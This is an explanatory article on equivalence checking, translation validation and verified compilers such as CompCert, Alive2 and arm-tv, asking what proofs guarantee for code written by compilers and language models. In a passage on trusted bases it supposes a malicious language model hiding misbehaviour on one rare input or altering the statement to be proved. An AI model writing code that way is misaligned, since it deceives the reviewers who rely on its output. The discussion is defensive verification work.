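# What equivalence checking and translation validation can guarantee for machine-written code

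## What does it mean to check machine-written code by proof?

Equivalence checking is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what programs do. An equivalence checker takes two programs and tries to prove that they give the same result on every permitted input. Translation validation applies a similar idea to compilers and other translators. After each run, a separate tool tries to prove that the translator's output is faithful to its input. Both methods have become more important because compilers, search programs and language models now write far more code than people can read.

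### Who writes low-level code

Low-level code is code close to what a processor executes. It includes machine instructions, assembly language, which represents those instructions as text, and the intermediate languages a compiler uses during translation. Nearly all of it comes from compilers, which translate languages such as C or Rust into machine instructions, and people write very little by hand. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, count three billion Android devices and two billion iOS devices whose operating systems were compiled with LLVM, an open-source compiler framework. Search programs produce a smaller share of low-level code. A superoptimiser, for instance, tries many short instruction sequences and keeps the fastest one that seems to do the job.

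Language models are the newest source of machine-written code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code shipped per engineer is eight times the 2021–2025 level. These figures cover all kinds of code, and presumably little of it is low-level.

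Human review has not sped up to match. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effect. Coding agents raised productivity, but reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and part of the gain never reached the firms' output. Reviewers can follow ordinary business software like this, but nobody routinely reviews compiled machine code.

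Testing scales better than reading, but a test covers only the input that somebody chose. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* gives an example of a difference that testing could miss. A compiler may simplify (i * 2000) / 1000 to i * 2. On a machine with 32-bit signed numbers that wrap around when they grow too large, the original expression gives −2147483 for i = 1073742, and the simplified one gives 2147484. This is the smallest positive i for which the results differ, so a test using any of the more than one million smaller positive values would pass.

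### Equivalence, refinement and an 8-bit example

A proof covers every input, but only relative to a definition of what the programs mean. That definition, called the *semantics* of the language, has a rule for each instruction that gives its effect on registers, memory and the rest of the machine's state. Writing a semantics is hard. LLVM's intermediate language has a reference manual in English, and when Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) translated it into logic in *Alive2*, they found an interaction between two features that had at least five possible meanings. Different parts of the compiler relied on different meanings, and as a result it had compiled real programs incorrectly.

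Once the semantics is fixed, two programs are *equivalent* if they give the same result on every permitted input. Usually one is a *reference program*, which people trust, and the other is the machine-written code. The reference program then serves as the *specification*, the formal statement of what the code should do. A proof takes its specification as given, so if the reference program has a fault, a proof of equivalence shows that the machine-written code has the same fault.

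Replacing x\*2/2 with x can change a program's result, even though the two expressions are equal in ordinary algebra. Suppose x is an unsigned 8-bit number, which ranges from 0 to 255. Arithmetic on these numbers wraps, meaning the processor keeps only the remainder after division by 256. If x is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps to 400 − 256 = 144, and half of 144 is 72. The two expressions agree for every x up to 127 and disagree for every x from 128 on, so they are not equivalent, and a compiler that replaces one with the other makes a mistake.

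For signed 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, whether x\*2/2 can be replaced by x depends on the language definition. C treats signed overflow as *undefined behaviour*, which means that the program may do anything once it happens. (C widens 8-bit values before multiplying them, so the example strictly belongs to an intermediate language like LLVM's, which has true 8-bit arithmetic and can attach a similar no-overflow rule to it.) If x = 100, the product, 200, is out of range, so x\*2/2 has no defined result and 100 is as acceptable as any other. For x from −64 to 63, nothing overflows and both expressions give x. A compiler may therefore replace x\*2/2 with x. It may not replace x with x\*2/2, because that would introduce undefined behaviour when x is 100, where x alone has a defined value.

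This one-way relation is *refinement*. A new program refines an old one if every behaviour of the new program is one that the old program allowed. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, spell out what this requires in LLVM, for every input:

- If the old program runs into immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, the new one may do anything.
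- If the old program returns *poison*, a meaningless value that spreads through later calculations, the new one may return any value but must not run into immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the old program returns a well-defined value, the new one must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behaviour.

Where nothing undefined can occur, refinement and equivalence coincide.

The rule for poison matters in practice. LLVM's language has an instruction that replaces one element of a vector. For a vector of 16 one-byte elements, the result is poison if the index is above 15. Berger and colleagues found that LLVM translated a load, a replacement and a store into a single ARM instruction that wrote one byte at the vector's address plus the index, without checking the index. An index of 40 would have overwritten unrelated memory, whereas the original program allowed only the vector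 itself to become useless. LLVM's developers fixed the translation by adding an instruction that reduces the index modulo 16. Ordinary tests could easily have missed the bug, because someone would have had to notice the corrupted memory and trace it back to the translation.

Languages leave such behaviour undefined on purpose so that compilers can produce faster code. The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) lists simplifying X\*2/2 to X among the gains, along with a more important one for loops. If a loop counts i up from 0 while i ≤ N, and overflow is undefined, the compiler can assume the loop runs exactly N + 1 times. If overflow wrapped instead, the loop would never end when N is the largest integer, and the compiler would have to allow for that. Optimisers use this freedom everywhere, so a checker that required strict equivalence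 would reject many correct compilations. Refinement is also transitive, so if each step of a compiler refines the one before, the final machine code refines the source.

### How a tool finds the proof

Most automatic checkers hand the question to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bits and arrays can be made true. The checker asks for a failure. In the unsigned example the query is whether some x from 0 to 255 satisfies

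(2x mod 256) / 2 ≠ x

and the solver can return x = 200. With signed numbers and undefined overflow, only inputs on which the original is defined can count as failures, so the query becomes

−128 ≤ 2x ≤ 127 and (2x) / 2 ≠ x

No x satisfies both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves refinement for all 256 values. Alive2, the validator for LLVM that Lopes and colleagues built, works this way on formulas that also describe memory, floating-point numbers and poison. Lopes and Regehr demonstrate it in *Alive2 Part 1* on a pair of functions much like the 8-bit pair. The first function divides x by y. The second returns 8888 if y is zero and divides otherwise. Alive2 proves that the second refines the first, and for the opposite direction it returns a counterexample with y = 0.

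The other way to get a proof is to use a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Somebody writes a proof in this software, and a small component, the *proof kernel*, accepts or rejects it. Proof assistants can handle statements that are hard for an SMT solver, such as the claim that a simplification holds for every word size, not just 8 bits. Writing these proofs used to take a lot of expert labour. Liao and colleagues have a language model write the difficult parts of each proof, and count a result only when Lean's proof kernel accepts it.

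### Three places to put the proof

One can prove a translator correct once, and the guarantee then covers every output. A compiler proved correct this way is called a *verified compiler*, and the best known is CompCert, which compiles C. In 1998, *Translation Validation*, by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, argued that proving a compiler correct is extremely complex, that the proof must be redone after every change to the compiler, however minor, and that this tends to freeze the compiler's design.

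One alternative to proving a compiler correct is to check each program it produces. An analyser receives the source and target programs and produces either a proof that the translation is correct or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. A second program, simple enough that a person could nearly verify it by inspection, then checks the proof.

The paper applies this method to a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, into C. One small SIGNAL program reads a number and counts down to 1 before it accepts the next, so an input of 3 gives the outputs 3, 2, 1. The compiled version does this in a C loop that runs several statements for each step. Pnueli and colleagues picked a point in the loop at which the variables of the two programs should correspond. They then proved that the two programs start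 in agreement and that every move of the C code either matches a permitted step of the SIGNAL program or leaves it idle, so by induction the programs never diverge.

The induction needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the run of the C program, and finding invariants is the hard part. Pnueli and colleagues thought no algorithm could find them for an arbitrary pair of programs. Their tool could find them because this compiler laid out every loop the same way.

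Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to a compiler in everyday use, the GNU C compiler (gcc). His validator compared the program before and after each of the compiler's passes, without changing gcc. It was about 10,500 lines long, roughly the size of one typical gcc pass, and he tested it while compiling gcc and the Linux kernel. It exposed known bugs in an older version of gcc. It also raised false alarms, where the translation was correct but the validator could not confirm it. These were rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about 10% of the compiled functions. In one 100-line test, the alarm for a real bug came with three false ones. A person has to look into each alarm, so for anyone who hopes to replace reading code with proof, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the number of bugs caught.

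The remaining option is to compare any two programs, even if neither was compiled from the other. The definition of refinement does not require a compiler, and Pnueli and colleagues already stressed that their comparison did not depend on how the output was produced. One of the Alive2 tools takes two files of LLVM code and checks each function that appears in both. One file could contain a person's slow, obvious version of a function and the other a language model's fast version.

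Checking code from a language model lacks the help that a compiler gives, often by accident. Necula's validator matched the branches of the old and new programs partly through serial numbers that gcc attaches to its instructions and carries along. A language model's code comes with no such record, and it may restructure a computation in ways that no compiler pass would. The definition of success is the same as in translation validation, but finding a proof can be much harder.

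### Proved, refuted or unknown

Necula notes that program equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose program A runs some program P and then returns 1, while program B returns 1 immediately. A and B are equivalent exactly when P finishes. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

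A *sound* checker never accepts a wrong program, and a *complete* checker accepts every correct one. No checker that always finishes can be both for programs in general, so tool builders give something up. A checker meant to provide a guarantee should stay sound, which leaves three possible verdicts: proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unknown.

Alive2 restricts the problem by following loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, which makes it decidable but leaves later iterations unchecked. Even so, as Regehr wrote in a reply below the post by Lopes and Regehr, the problem is often intractable, and the tool stops without an answer when the solver runs out of time.

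How often the result is "unknown" depends heavily on the code. In 2021 Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 while compiling the database engine SQLite. The optimiser made about 12,200 changes to functions, counting each step that altered a function as a separate change. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and refuted 38. Roughly four fifths ended as unknown, because the tool ran out of time or memory on about 2,200 and another 7,543 involved LLVM features it did not support. In 2026 Liao and colleagues used their language model and Lean to settle 147 of 148 transformations, but these were selected examples, not a whole application.

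### What the guarantee rests on

A verdict of "proved" depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold of the running system but is not itself proved. For Alive2, the trusted base contains the tool's own 23,000 lines of C++, the SMT solver Z3 (in which Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs), and the LLVM code that reads the input files. Larger projects have longer lists. The original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, assumed the correctness of the C compiler, the hand-written assembly, the hardware and its management, the boot code and the handling of virtual memory. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) lists these assumptions and then removes the compiler from them.

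None of these lists includes the code's author, and this is the main attraction of proof for machine-written code. A refinement proof shows that, under a given semantics, the new program does only what the old one allowed on every input. The proof assumes nothing about who wrote the new program, how well or for what purpose. Testing and review do depend on the author. Testers pick inputs likely to expose mistakes, but an author who wanted to hide something could make the code misbehave on a single input out of 2¹²⁸. Reviewers rely on names, comments and the author's reputation. A sound check covers every input, including that one, and works the same way whether the code came from a careless language model, a malicious one or a buggy compiler.

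This works only if the user treats "unknown" as a rejection and the code's author does not control the statement being proved. Otherwise, code too tangled to analyse could be accepted without a proof, or the author could change what the proof establishes. Treating "unknown" as a rejection also rejects some good code. Liao and colleagues accept a proof from their language model only if both programs and the theorem are unchanged, the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and no step is a placeholder, which Lean would otherwise accept with a warning.

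## Can a compiler be proved correct once, so that nobody reads its output?

Programmers rarely read compiled code, but some makers of safety-critical software have switched off all compiler optimisations and had people review the assembly code, according to Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). The reviews were slow and still missed errors, and the programs ran slower without optimisation. Leroy's alternative was to prove the compiler itself correct. CompCert, which he and his colleagues at the French research institute Inria first released in 2008, translates a large part of C into assembly language and comes with a machine-checked proof.

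### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem is about what an outside observer can see of a running program. A *behaviour* consists of the program's input and output operations, together with how the run ends. The program may finish, continue forever, or "go wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, Comp(S) = OK(C) for "the compiler accepts S and produces C", and S ⇓ B for "S runs with behaviour B". Then, for all S and C, and for every behaviour B that does not go wrong:

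if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

The theorem guarantees nothing when compilation fails. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, although it would be useless. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a source program that goes wrong, so somebody still has to make sure that the C code never reads past the end of an array. CompCert slightly reduces the number of programs that go wrong by defining some operations that the C standard leaves undefined. Signed overflow has a definite result in CompCert's version of C, so the compiler can't simplify x\*2/2 to x.

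This theorem starts from what the source program does, whereas refinement requires that the source allow everything the compiled code does. The theorem still implies refinement because Leroy assumes that both languages are deterministic, meaning that a program's behaviour depends only on its inputs. If the compiled code has behaviour B, it therefore can't have any other. Leroy chose this direction because it is much easier to prove. The proof can follow the source program's execution one step at a time.

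### One step of the proof

The 2009 version of CompCert had 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and PowerPC assembly. Early passes resolve types and reduce C's loops to a single kind. RTL, a language in the middle of the chain, represents a function as a graph of simple instructions that work on an unlimited supply of variables. Later passes fit those variables into the processor's registers, lay out the stack and choose the final instructions. Each language has a formal semantics, and each pass has its own proof. Refinement is transitive, so the separate proofs combine into one for the whole chain.

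The proof of a pass is usually a *simulation*. Leroy defines a relation between the states of the old program and the states of the new one. He shows that whenever the old program takes a step, the new program can take steps that perform the same input and output and end in a related state. If the two programs start in related states, they stay in related states for the whole run.

Register allocation is the pass that assigns RTL's variables to registers. Suppose the program contains c = a + b, and that it will use b again later but not a. The allocator can then put both a and c in register R1, with b in R2. With a = 3 and b = 4, the step looks like this:

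| | Before allocation | After allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | c = a + b | R1 = R1 + R2 |
| State before the step | a = 3, b = 4 | R1 = 3, R2 = 4 |
| State after the step | a = 3, b = 4, c = 7 | R1 = 7, R2 = 4 |

Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal its register only while the variable is *live*, meaning that the program may still read its current value. After the addition, the live variables are b and c, and both equal their registers, so the relation still holds. A relation that covered every variable would hold before the addition but fail after it, because a is still 3 while R1 is now 7. If the program needed a later, a would be live and Leroy's relation would fail too, so a and c could not share a register. The actual proof covers arbitrary values and every kind of instruction.

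The whole development came to 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and took about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the semantics of the languages 10% and the proofs 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of algorithm. Someone who trusts the proof kernel can skip both the proofs and the algorithms. The semantics, roughly 4,200 lines, still need a human reader, because a mistake there changes what the theorem means. Leroy thought this was perhaps the most delicate issue of all, and suggested expert review and testing. (A possible mismatch between two formal versions of C is also part of why the seL4 developers did not use CompCert.)

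### Leaving a pass unproved and proving its checker

Deciding which variables can share registers is a hard combinatorial problem, and compilers solve it with complicated heuristics. CompCert ran Leroy's heuristic as unproved code and passed the result to a small checker that he had written and proved correct in Rocq. The checker checked that no two conflicting variables shared a register, that no variable occupied a register reserved at that point for something else, and that integers and floating-point numbers went to registers of the right kind. If a check failed, compilation stopped.

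Checking a register allocator's output after each run, instead of proving the allocator correct, saved a lot of work. A blog post from Gallium, the Inria team behind CompCert, mentions that a full proof of one allocation heuristic took 4,800 lines. The intern who wrote the post replaced CompCert's allocator with an experimental one based on integer programming. He did not have to prove anything about the new algorithm, but he did have to update the proved checker for the entire pass. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) describes the checker's design. The experimental allocator improved some extreme cases but did little for ordinary benchmarks. CompCert itself moved to a new allocator, with validation after each run, in version 2.0 in 2013.

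The general principle comes from *Formal verification of translation validators* (Tristan and Leroy, 2008). Suppose a validator V has been proved to accept a pair of programs only when the second preserves the meaning of the first. Then any compiler, however unreliable, becomes a verified compiler if we run V on each result and report an error when V rejects it. The theorem is trivial, as Tristan and Leroy say, but it means that the proof effort depends on the complexity of the validator, not on that of the optimiser.

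They applied it to instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor can overlap them. A plausible checker for this can still be unsound. For example, a checker that compared only final values would accept x := x / 0; x := 1 as a replacement for x := 1, because both end by setting x to 1, although the new code crashes. Tristan and Leroy's validator therefore also records every operation that might fail, and rejects new code containing one that the old code lacked. They also built a validator for trace scheduling, which can move instructions across branches. *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling* (2022) presents another scheduler that can do this, in which proved checkers again test what unproved code produces.

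A proved validator can't guarantee that compilation will succeed. If the unproved scheduler makes a mistake, the validator protects the user from wrong code, but compilation fails. In *Fully Verified Instruction Scheduling*, Yang, Shirako and Sarkar (2024) object to validation for this reason and go back to proving the scheduling algorithm itself.

### Six CPU-years of random tests

If CompCert's theorem holds in practice, testers should find no wrong translations in the proved passes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums they printed. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

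The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. A program that depended on any of these could produce different checksums even if every compiler were correct. Csmith avoids this by analysing each program as it generates it and adding run-time checks, for instance around arithmetic that might overflow.

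Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. GCC accounted for 79 and LLVM for 202, but those two received most of the testing, so the counts can't be used to rank the compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a check of whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled code returned "true".

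CompCert was one of the 11. The first expression it mistranslated was −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1 (true). CompCert returned 0, as if −1 were a very large unsigned number. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which runs before the proved passes. Two others concerned large stack frames on the PowerPC. CompCert generated an offset of −44432 for an instruction with room for only 16 bits, because its semantics of PowerPC assembly did not include the limit. The assembler rejected the code, so no faulty program resulted.

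Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and as of early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong translation. They never found the optimiser bugs that turned up in all the other compilers. Csmith was built mainly to find such bugs, so this result is fairly strong evidence for the proof. But Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the tests did not cover the whole language.

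### What remains outside the proof

A decade later, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code, in the official version and two offshoots. Like Yang and colleagues, they found no bugs in the verified parts, and the bugs they did find were at the two ends of the compiler.

CompCert must first turn a text file into the data structure where its proof begins. It has had a proved parser since 2014 and a proved type checker since 2015. Macro expansion, splitting the text into symbols, and elaboration, which simplifies the parsed program and adds types, remain unproved. In one program Monniaux and Boulmé describe, a global array t has three elements and a local array t has four. The next declaration uses the size of t. Under the C standard, t here means the local array, but CompCert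 used the global one and created an array of length 3.

Most of the bugs were at the other end, after the proved passes. Those passes stop at an abstract form of assembly, which includes *pseudo-instructions* such as "copy this block of memory". Unproved code expands these into real instructions, and does the same for built-in functions that give C programmers access to special processor features. The code that expanded the memory copy checked incorrectly whether two of its registers were the same. On four processor families, this produced incorrect code that compiled, assembled and linked without any error or warning.

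More unproved code then prints each instruction as text. The assembler rejects malformed text, but CompCert sometimes printed valid but wrong instructions. Some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third had their arguments in the wrong order, and one of CompCert's offshoots printed "and" instead of "nand". Nobody had noticed because compiled programs rarely use these instructions.

An outside assembler and linker, such as those that come with GCC, turn the text into a binary. CompCert's developers have proved a result about compiling files separately and linking them, but it does not cover the linker program itself. If a program also calls functions built by another compiler, both compilers must agree on details such as which registers carry the arguments. CompCert's manual lists the differences, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that the list rests on human analysis. CompCert also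 assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, a proved optimisation could therefore delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that does.

The most instructive mistakes were in the specification of the pseudo-instructions, which lists the registers that each one overwrites. On several processors the list was incomplete. The omissions seem to have been harmless, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that relied on one of those registers keeping its value, proved it correct against the incomplete list, and ended up with a compiler that generated wrong code.

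Monniaux and Boulmé would first check CompCert's model of assembly language, and its conventions for working with other code, against the platform on which the programs run. For the printing and expansion bugs, they recommend ordinary software engineering, such as systematic tests of every case. They think academics worry too much about the machinery that turns Rocq definitions into a running compiler. They know of no bug there that made CompCert generate wrong code. Version 3.17, from February 2026, fixed problems in other places, namely the elaboration of switch statements, some compile-time arithmetic in the front end, and unsupported memory-addressing modes on 64-bit ARM, according to NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*. Users can also avoid the unproved features, as the developers of a nuclear safety platform do in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C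 Platform* (2026).

### CakeML: from source text to machine code

CakeML is a research project built around a functional language based on Standard ML. Its verified compiler covers every stage from splitting source text into symbols, through parsing and type inference, to generating machine code, so it needs no unproved printer or outside assembler. The back end supports six processor architectures, and Myreen (2021) counts eight intermediate languages, each with several passes.

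CompCert has another weak point that CakeML removes. CompCert's proof is about definitions in Rocq, but the compiler that people run is made by translating those definitions into OCaml and then compiling the OCaml to machine code, and neither step is proved correct. CakeML's developers run their compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL and obtain a theorem about the resulting machine code, so the proof covers the compiler that people run. Users must still trust that CakeML's semantics matches what programmers expect and that the model of the processor matches the hardware.

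Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that cutting out OCaml is safer in practice. Doing so removes a lot of unproved code, but millions of runs have tested that code, while only a few projects use a specialised code generator. Models of real processors are also easy to get wrong. Csmith exposed a problem with oversized constants in CompCert, and the same problem later appeared in CakeML's version for MIPS-64 processors. CakeML's larger limitation is its language, since the proof doesn't help someone whose program is in C.

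### The price in speed

Leroy described CompCert's techniques as textbook compiler technology from the early 1990s. On a small set of benchmarks in 2009, the code it generated was on average 7% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 1 and 12% slower at level 2. According to CompCert's current manual, its code achieves about 90% of the performance of GCC 11's at level 1 on 64-bit ARM, which is "decent but not outstanding". In an older comparison on CompCert's website, it was about 20% behind GCC 4 at level 3.

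CompCert has kept developing, although Pnueli and colleagues feared that such proofs would freeze a compiler's design. It now supports ARM, x86 and RISC-V as well as PowerPC, and version 3.16, from September 2025, improved the optimisation of 64-bit arithmetic. But 18 years after its first release it is still slower than a compiler without a proof, and most developers accept occasional bugs in GCC or LLVM in exchange for the speed.

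### Why a language model has no such theorem

The proof for register allocation works because the pass handles each kind of instruction by a fixed rule, and Leroy could show that each rule keeps the executions of the two programs matched. A language model has no fixed rule for translating an addition. Its output is computed from billions of learned numbers, usually with some random choice, and nobody knows how to divide that computation into cases for a proof. A theorem that the model translates every source program correctly would probably be false anyway, since language models make mistakes and one wrong translation would refute it. When somebody asks for code in English, the theorem cannot be stated, because there is no source program with a formal meaning.

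A language model could write a compiler pass together with its proof, and the theorem would then cover everything that pass produced, but not code the model wrote directly.

Tristan and Leroy's theorem is more useful for that code because it assumes nothing about the translator. They explicitly allow a translator that uses probabilistic methods and is right most of the time. If there is a reference program, a proved validator can check a language model's output against it, and any output the validator can't confirm is rejected. The model and validator together are then a verified compiler by Tristan and Leroy's definition.

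The problem then is that the validator may reject too much correct code. Tristan and Leroy could keep such rejections rare because they knew what their scheduler did. In the simpler of their two cases, it only reordered instructions between one branch and the next, so they designed the validator to check that kind of reordering. A language model's code doesn't follow such a pattern, so a validator designed for reordering would reject nearly all of it. The result would be close to Leroy's example of a verified compiler that never compiles anything.

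## How does a validator prove that one compiled function is right?

Unlike Tristan and Leroy's validator, which is built around one kind of change, Alive2 can check any change to a function in LLVM's intermediate language, whether one of LLVM's own passes or a language model made it. Berger and colleagues built a newer tool, arm-tv, on top of Alive2 to extend the check to the machine instructions that phones run.

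### From two functions to one formula

Alive2 compares functions without running them. As Lopes and colleagues describe, it builds two logical expressions, in terms of the function's inputs, for each value a function computes. One gives the value as a string of bits, and the other is true when the value is poison. Alive2 also builds one expression for the whole function, which is true when a run hits immediate undefined behaviour.

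Write s for the old function's result, Pₛ for "the old result is poison" and Uₛ for "the old function hits immediate undefined behaviour". Write t, Pₜ and Uₜ for the same things in the new function. Leaving memory aside, an input breaks the three rules of refinement exactly when

not Uₛ and (Uₜ or (not Pₛ and (Pₜ or s ≠ t)))

Alive2 asks the SMT solver Z3 for an input that makes this formula true.

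For one-bit values x and y, LLVM's "select" instruction can express "if x is 1, return y, otherwise return 0". The "and" instruction returns 1 if both are 1. Each input can be 0, 1 or poison, and the two instructions agree on all nine combinations except x = 0 with y poison. Select then returns 0 because it never uses y, but "and" returns poison, and branching on poison is immediate undefined behaviour. Replacing select with "and" is therefore wrong, and the solver returns x = 0 with y poison as the counterexample. LLVM was making this replacement in 2021. This and a similar replacement for "or" caused most of the failures that Alive2 reported during the compilation of SQLite and four other programs.

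The opposite replacement is correct. The old result is now poison whenever either input is poison, so "not Pₛ" leaves only well-defined inputs, and on those the two results are equal. No input satisfies the formula, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

An "unsatisfiable" result is much stronger than a failure to find a counterexample, because the solver returns it only after ruling out every input. The solver turns arithmetic on fixed-size numbers into a circuit of simple logic gates, then uses deduction to rule out whole groups of inputs at a time.

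The query gets harder when the old function may return any of several results for one input. LLVM has a value called *undef*, used mostly for uninitialised memory, which can yield a different number each time the program reads it. If x is undef, x + x can be odd. Alive2 must then search for a result that the new function can produce but the old one cannot, under any choice of those numbers. Z3 sometimes stops without answering such queries. LLVM has since deprecated undef, according to Liao and colleagues.

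In practice Alive2 splits the question into seven smaller queries, which are easier for the solver and give more specific error messages. The first checks whether the assumptions about the inputs can all hold at once. If they contradicted each other, no input would satisfy them and any change would pass. The other six compare undefined behaviour, whether the function returns, poison, undef, ordinary values and memory.

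Alive2 also has no rules for many LLVM operations. The 2021 version covered only 54 of 258 general-purpose built-in operations. Alive2 treats an unsupported operation as an unknown function that might change any memory and return anything. If the proof succeeds under this assumption, it also holds for the real operation. If the solver finds a counterexample that depends on the assumed behaviour, Alive2 lists the feature that prevented a proof instead of reporting a bug.

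### What Alive2 found in LLVM

LLVM's developers already had about 36,000 small test functions for changes at this level, and the compiler rarely failed them. These tests mostly compare the compiler's output with an expected output that somebody wrote, so a test passes if its author made the same mistake as the compiler. When Lopes and colleagues ran the same functions through Alive2, they found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen of these came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that were bound to fail under such a tool. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 bugs, and LLVM had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared in 2021. The work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's language manual.

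One of the bugs was in a pass that speeds up code by adding several numbers at once. The original code computed ((a + b) + c) + d, with a flag that turns signed overflow into poison. The new code computed a + c and b + d together, then added the two sums, and kept the flag. In 8-bit arithmetic with a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, the original sums are 0, 100 and 0, all in range. In the new version, a + c is 200, which overflows, so the result is poison. The fix was to drop the flag, so that 200 wraps to −56, −200 wraps to 56, and the total is 0 again.

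Lopes and colleagues also tested whether Alive2 misses bugs by running it on 36 miscompilations that other people had reported. It caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop and another appeared only after about 65,000 iterations. Alive2 missed the other five because it assumed that a called function never modifies the caller's local variables, even when the function has their addresses. A "proved" verdict from the 2021 version was therefore unreliable for code that passes such addresses to other functions.

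### Down to ARM instructions and back

Alive2 on its own stops at the intermediate language. The code that turns this language into machine instructions, LLVM's *backends*, comes to about a million lines of C++ and does a lot of optimising of its own. To check the backend for 64-bit ARM processors, arm-tv takes four steps:

1. It has LLVM compile the function to ARM assembly.
2. It *lifts* the assembly, which means translating each ARM instruction back into LLVM's intermediate language.
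3. It runs LLVM's optimiser on the lifted code to make it shorter.
4. It uses a modified Alive2 to check that the result refines the original function.

Lifting ARM code to LLVM is hard because LLVM's instructions leave more undefined than ARM's do. In LLVM, dividing by zero is immediate undefined behaviour, but ARM's division instruction returns 0. If arm-tv translated ARM's division directly into LLVM's, the lifted code would have undefined behaviour that the processor doesn't have. The lifter therefore adds explicit checks for the inputs on which LLVM's division is undefined. For a function that only divides one number by another, the lifted code has 313 instructions, which the optimiser reduces to ten. Alive2 can then confirm that the lifted code refines the original function. When the divisor is zero, the original function allows any behaviour, so returning 0 is allowed.

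Most of those 313 instructions set up a simulated processor, with its registers, condition flags and a 4 KB stack. ARM's calling conventions specify what some registers contain when a function starts. The other registers start with arbitrary values, so if the compiled code wrongly relies on one of them being zero, the solver can set it to another number and expose the mistake. The tool also checks that the function restores the registers it must preserve for its caller, and that the stack pointer stays aligned to 16 bytes.

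The third step adds LLVM's optimiser to the trusted base, which is awkward in a tool for checking LLVM. Berger and colleagues first tried to avoid this by writing their own simplifier, but it was complicated and much weaker. They have seen a few alarms that came from the optimiser instead of the backend. An optimiser bug could in principle also hide a backend bug.

The lifter is in the trusted base too, and Berger and colleagues built it twice. For one version, they wrote rules for about 1,400 instructions by hand from ARM's 4,000-page manual, and testing revealed many mistakes. For the other, they derived the rules from ARM's published machine-readable specification. This version was almost entirely correct from the start, and on LLVM's tests it lacked 11 instructions, while the handwritten version lacked 641. It still needed about 2,000 lines of handwritten translation code, but that is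 far less for a person to check than the handwritten rules.

### Pointers that lose their history

A pointer in LLVM's language has an address and a *provenance*, which determines the block of memory the program may use it to access. In assembly, a pointer is just a 64-bit integer that the program can use to access any address.

Berger and colleagues describe a C function that takes two pointers, p and q. If they are equal, it stores 3 through p, and otherwise it stores 3 through q. LLVM compiles this to a single store through q, which is correct on the processor because equal pointers refer to the same place. But suppose p points to the start of one array, and q points just past the end of the array before it. The two addresses are equal, so the original function stores through p, which is legal. The lifted code stores through q, outside the array that q belongs to. That is undefined behavior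 under LLVM's rules, so Alive2 would report a bug even though the compilation is correct.

A better lifter can't solve this, because the assembly has no record of provenance. Berger and colleagues instead gave Alive2 an "assembly mode", in which lifted code may use any pointer to access any valid memory. At first this made Alive2 so slow that it sometimes failed on functions with only two memory operations, since every pointer might now refer to every block. They recovered some of the speed by reusing facts from the original function. If the original has undefined behaviour unless p points inside a valid block, Alive2 can assume that p does when it analyses the lifted code, because the compiled code may do anything on other inputs.

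### Index 20 in a vector of 16 bytes

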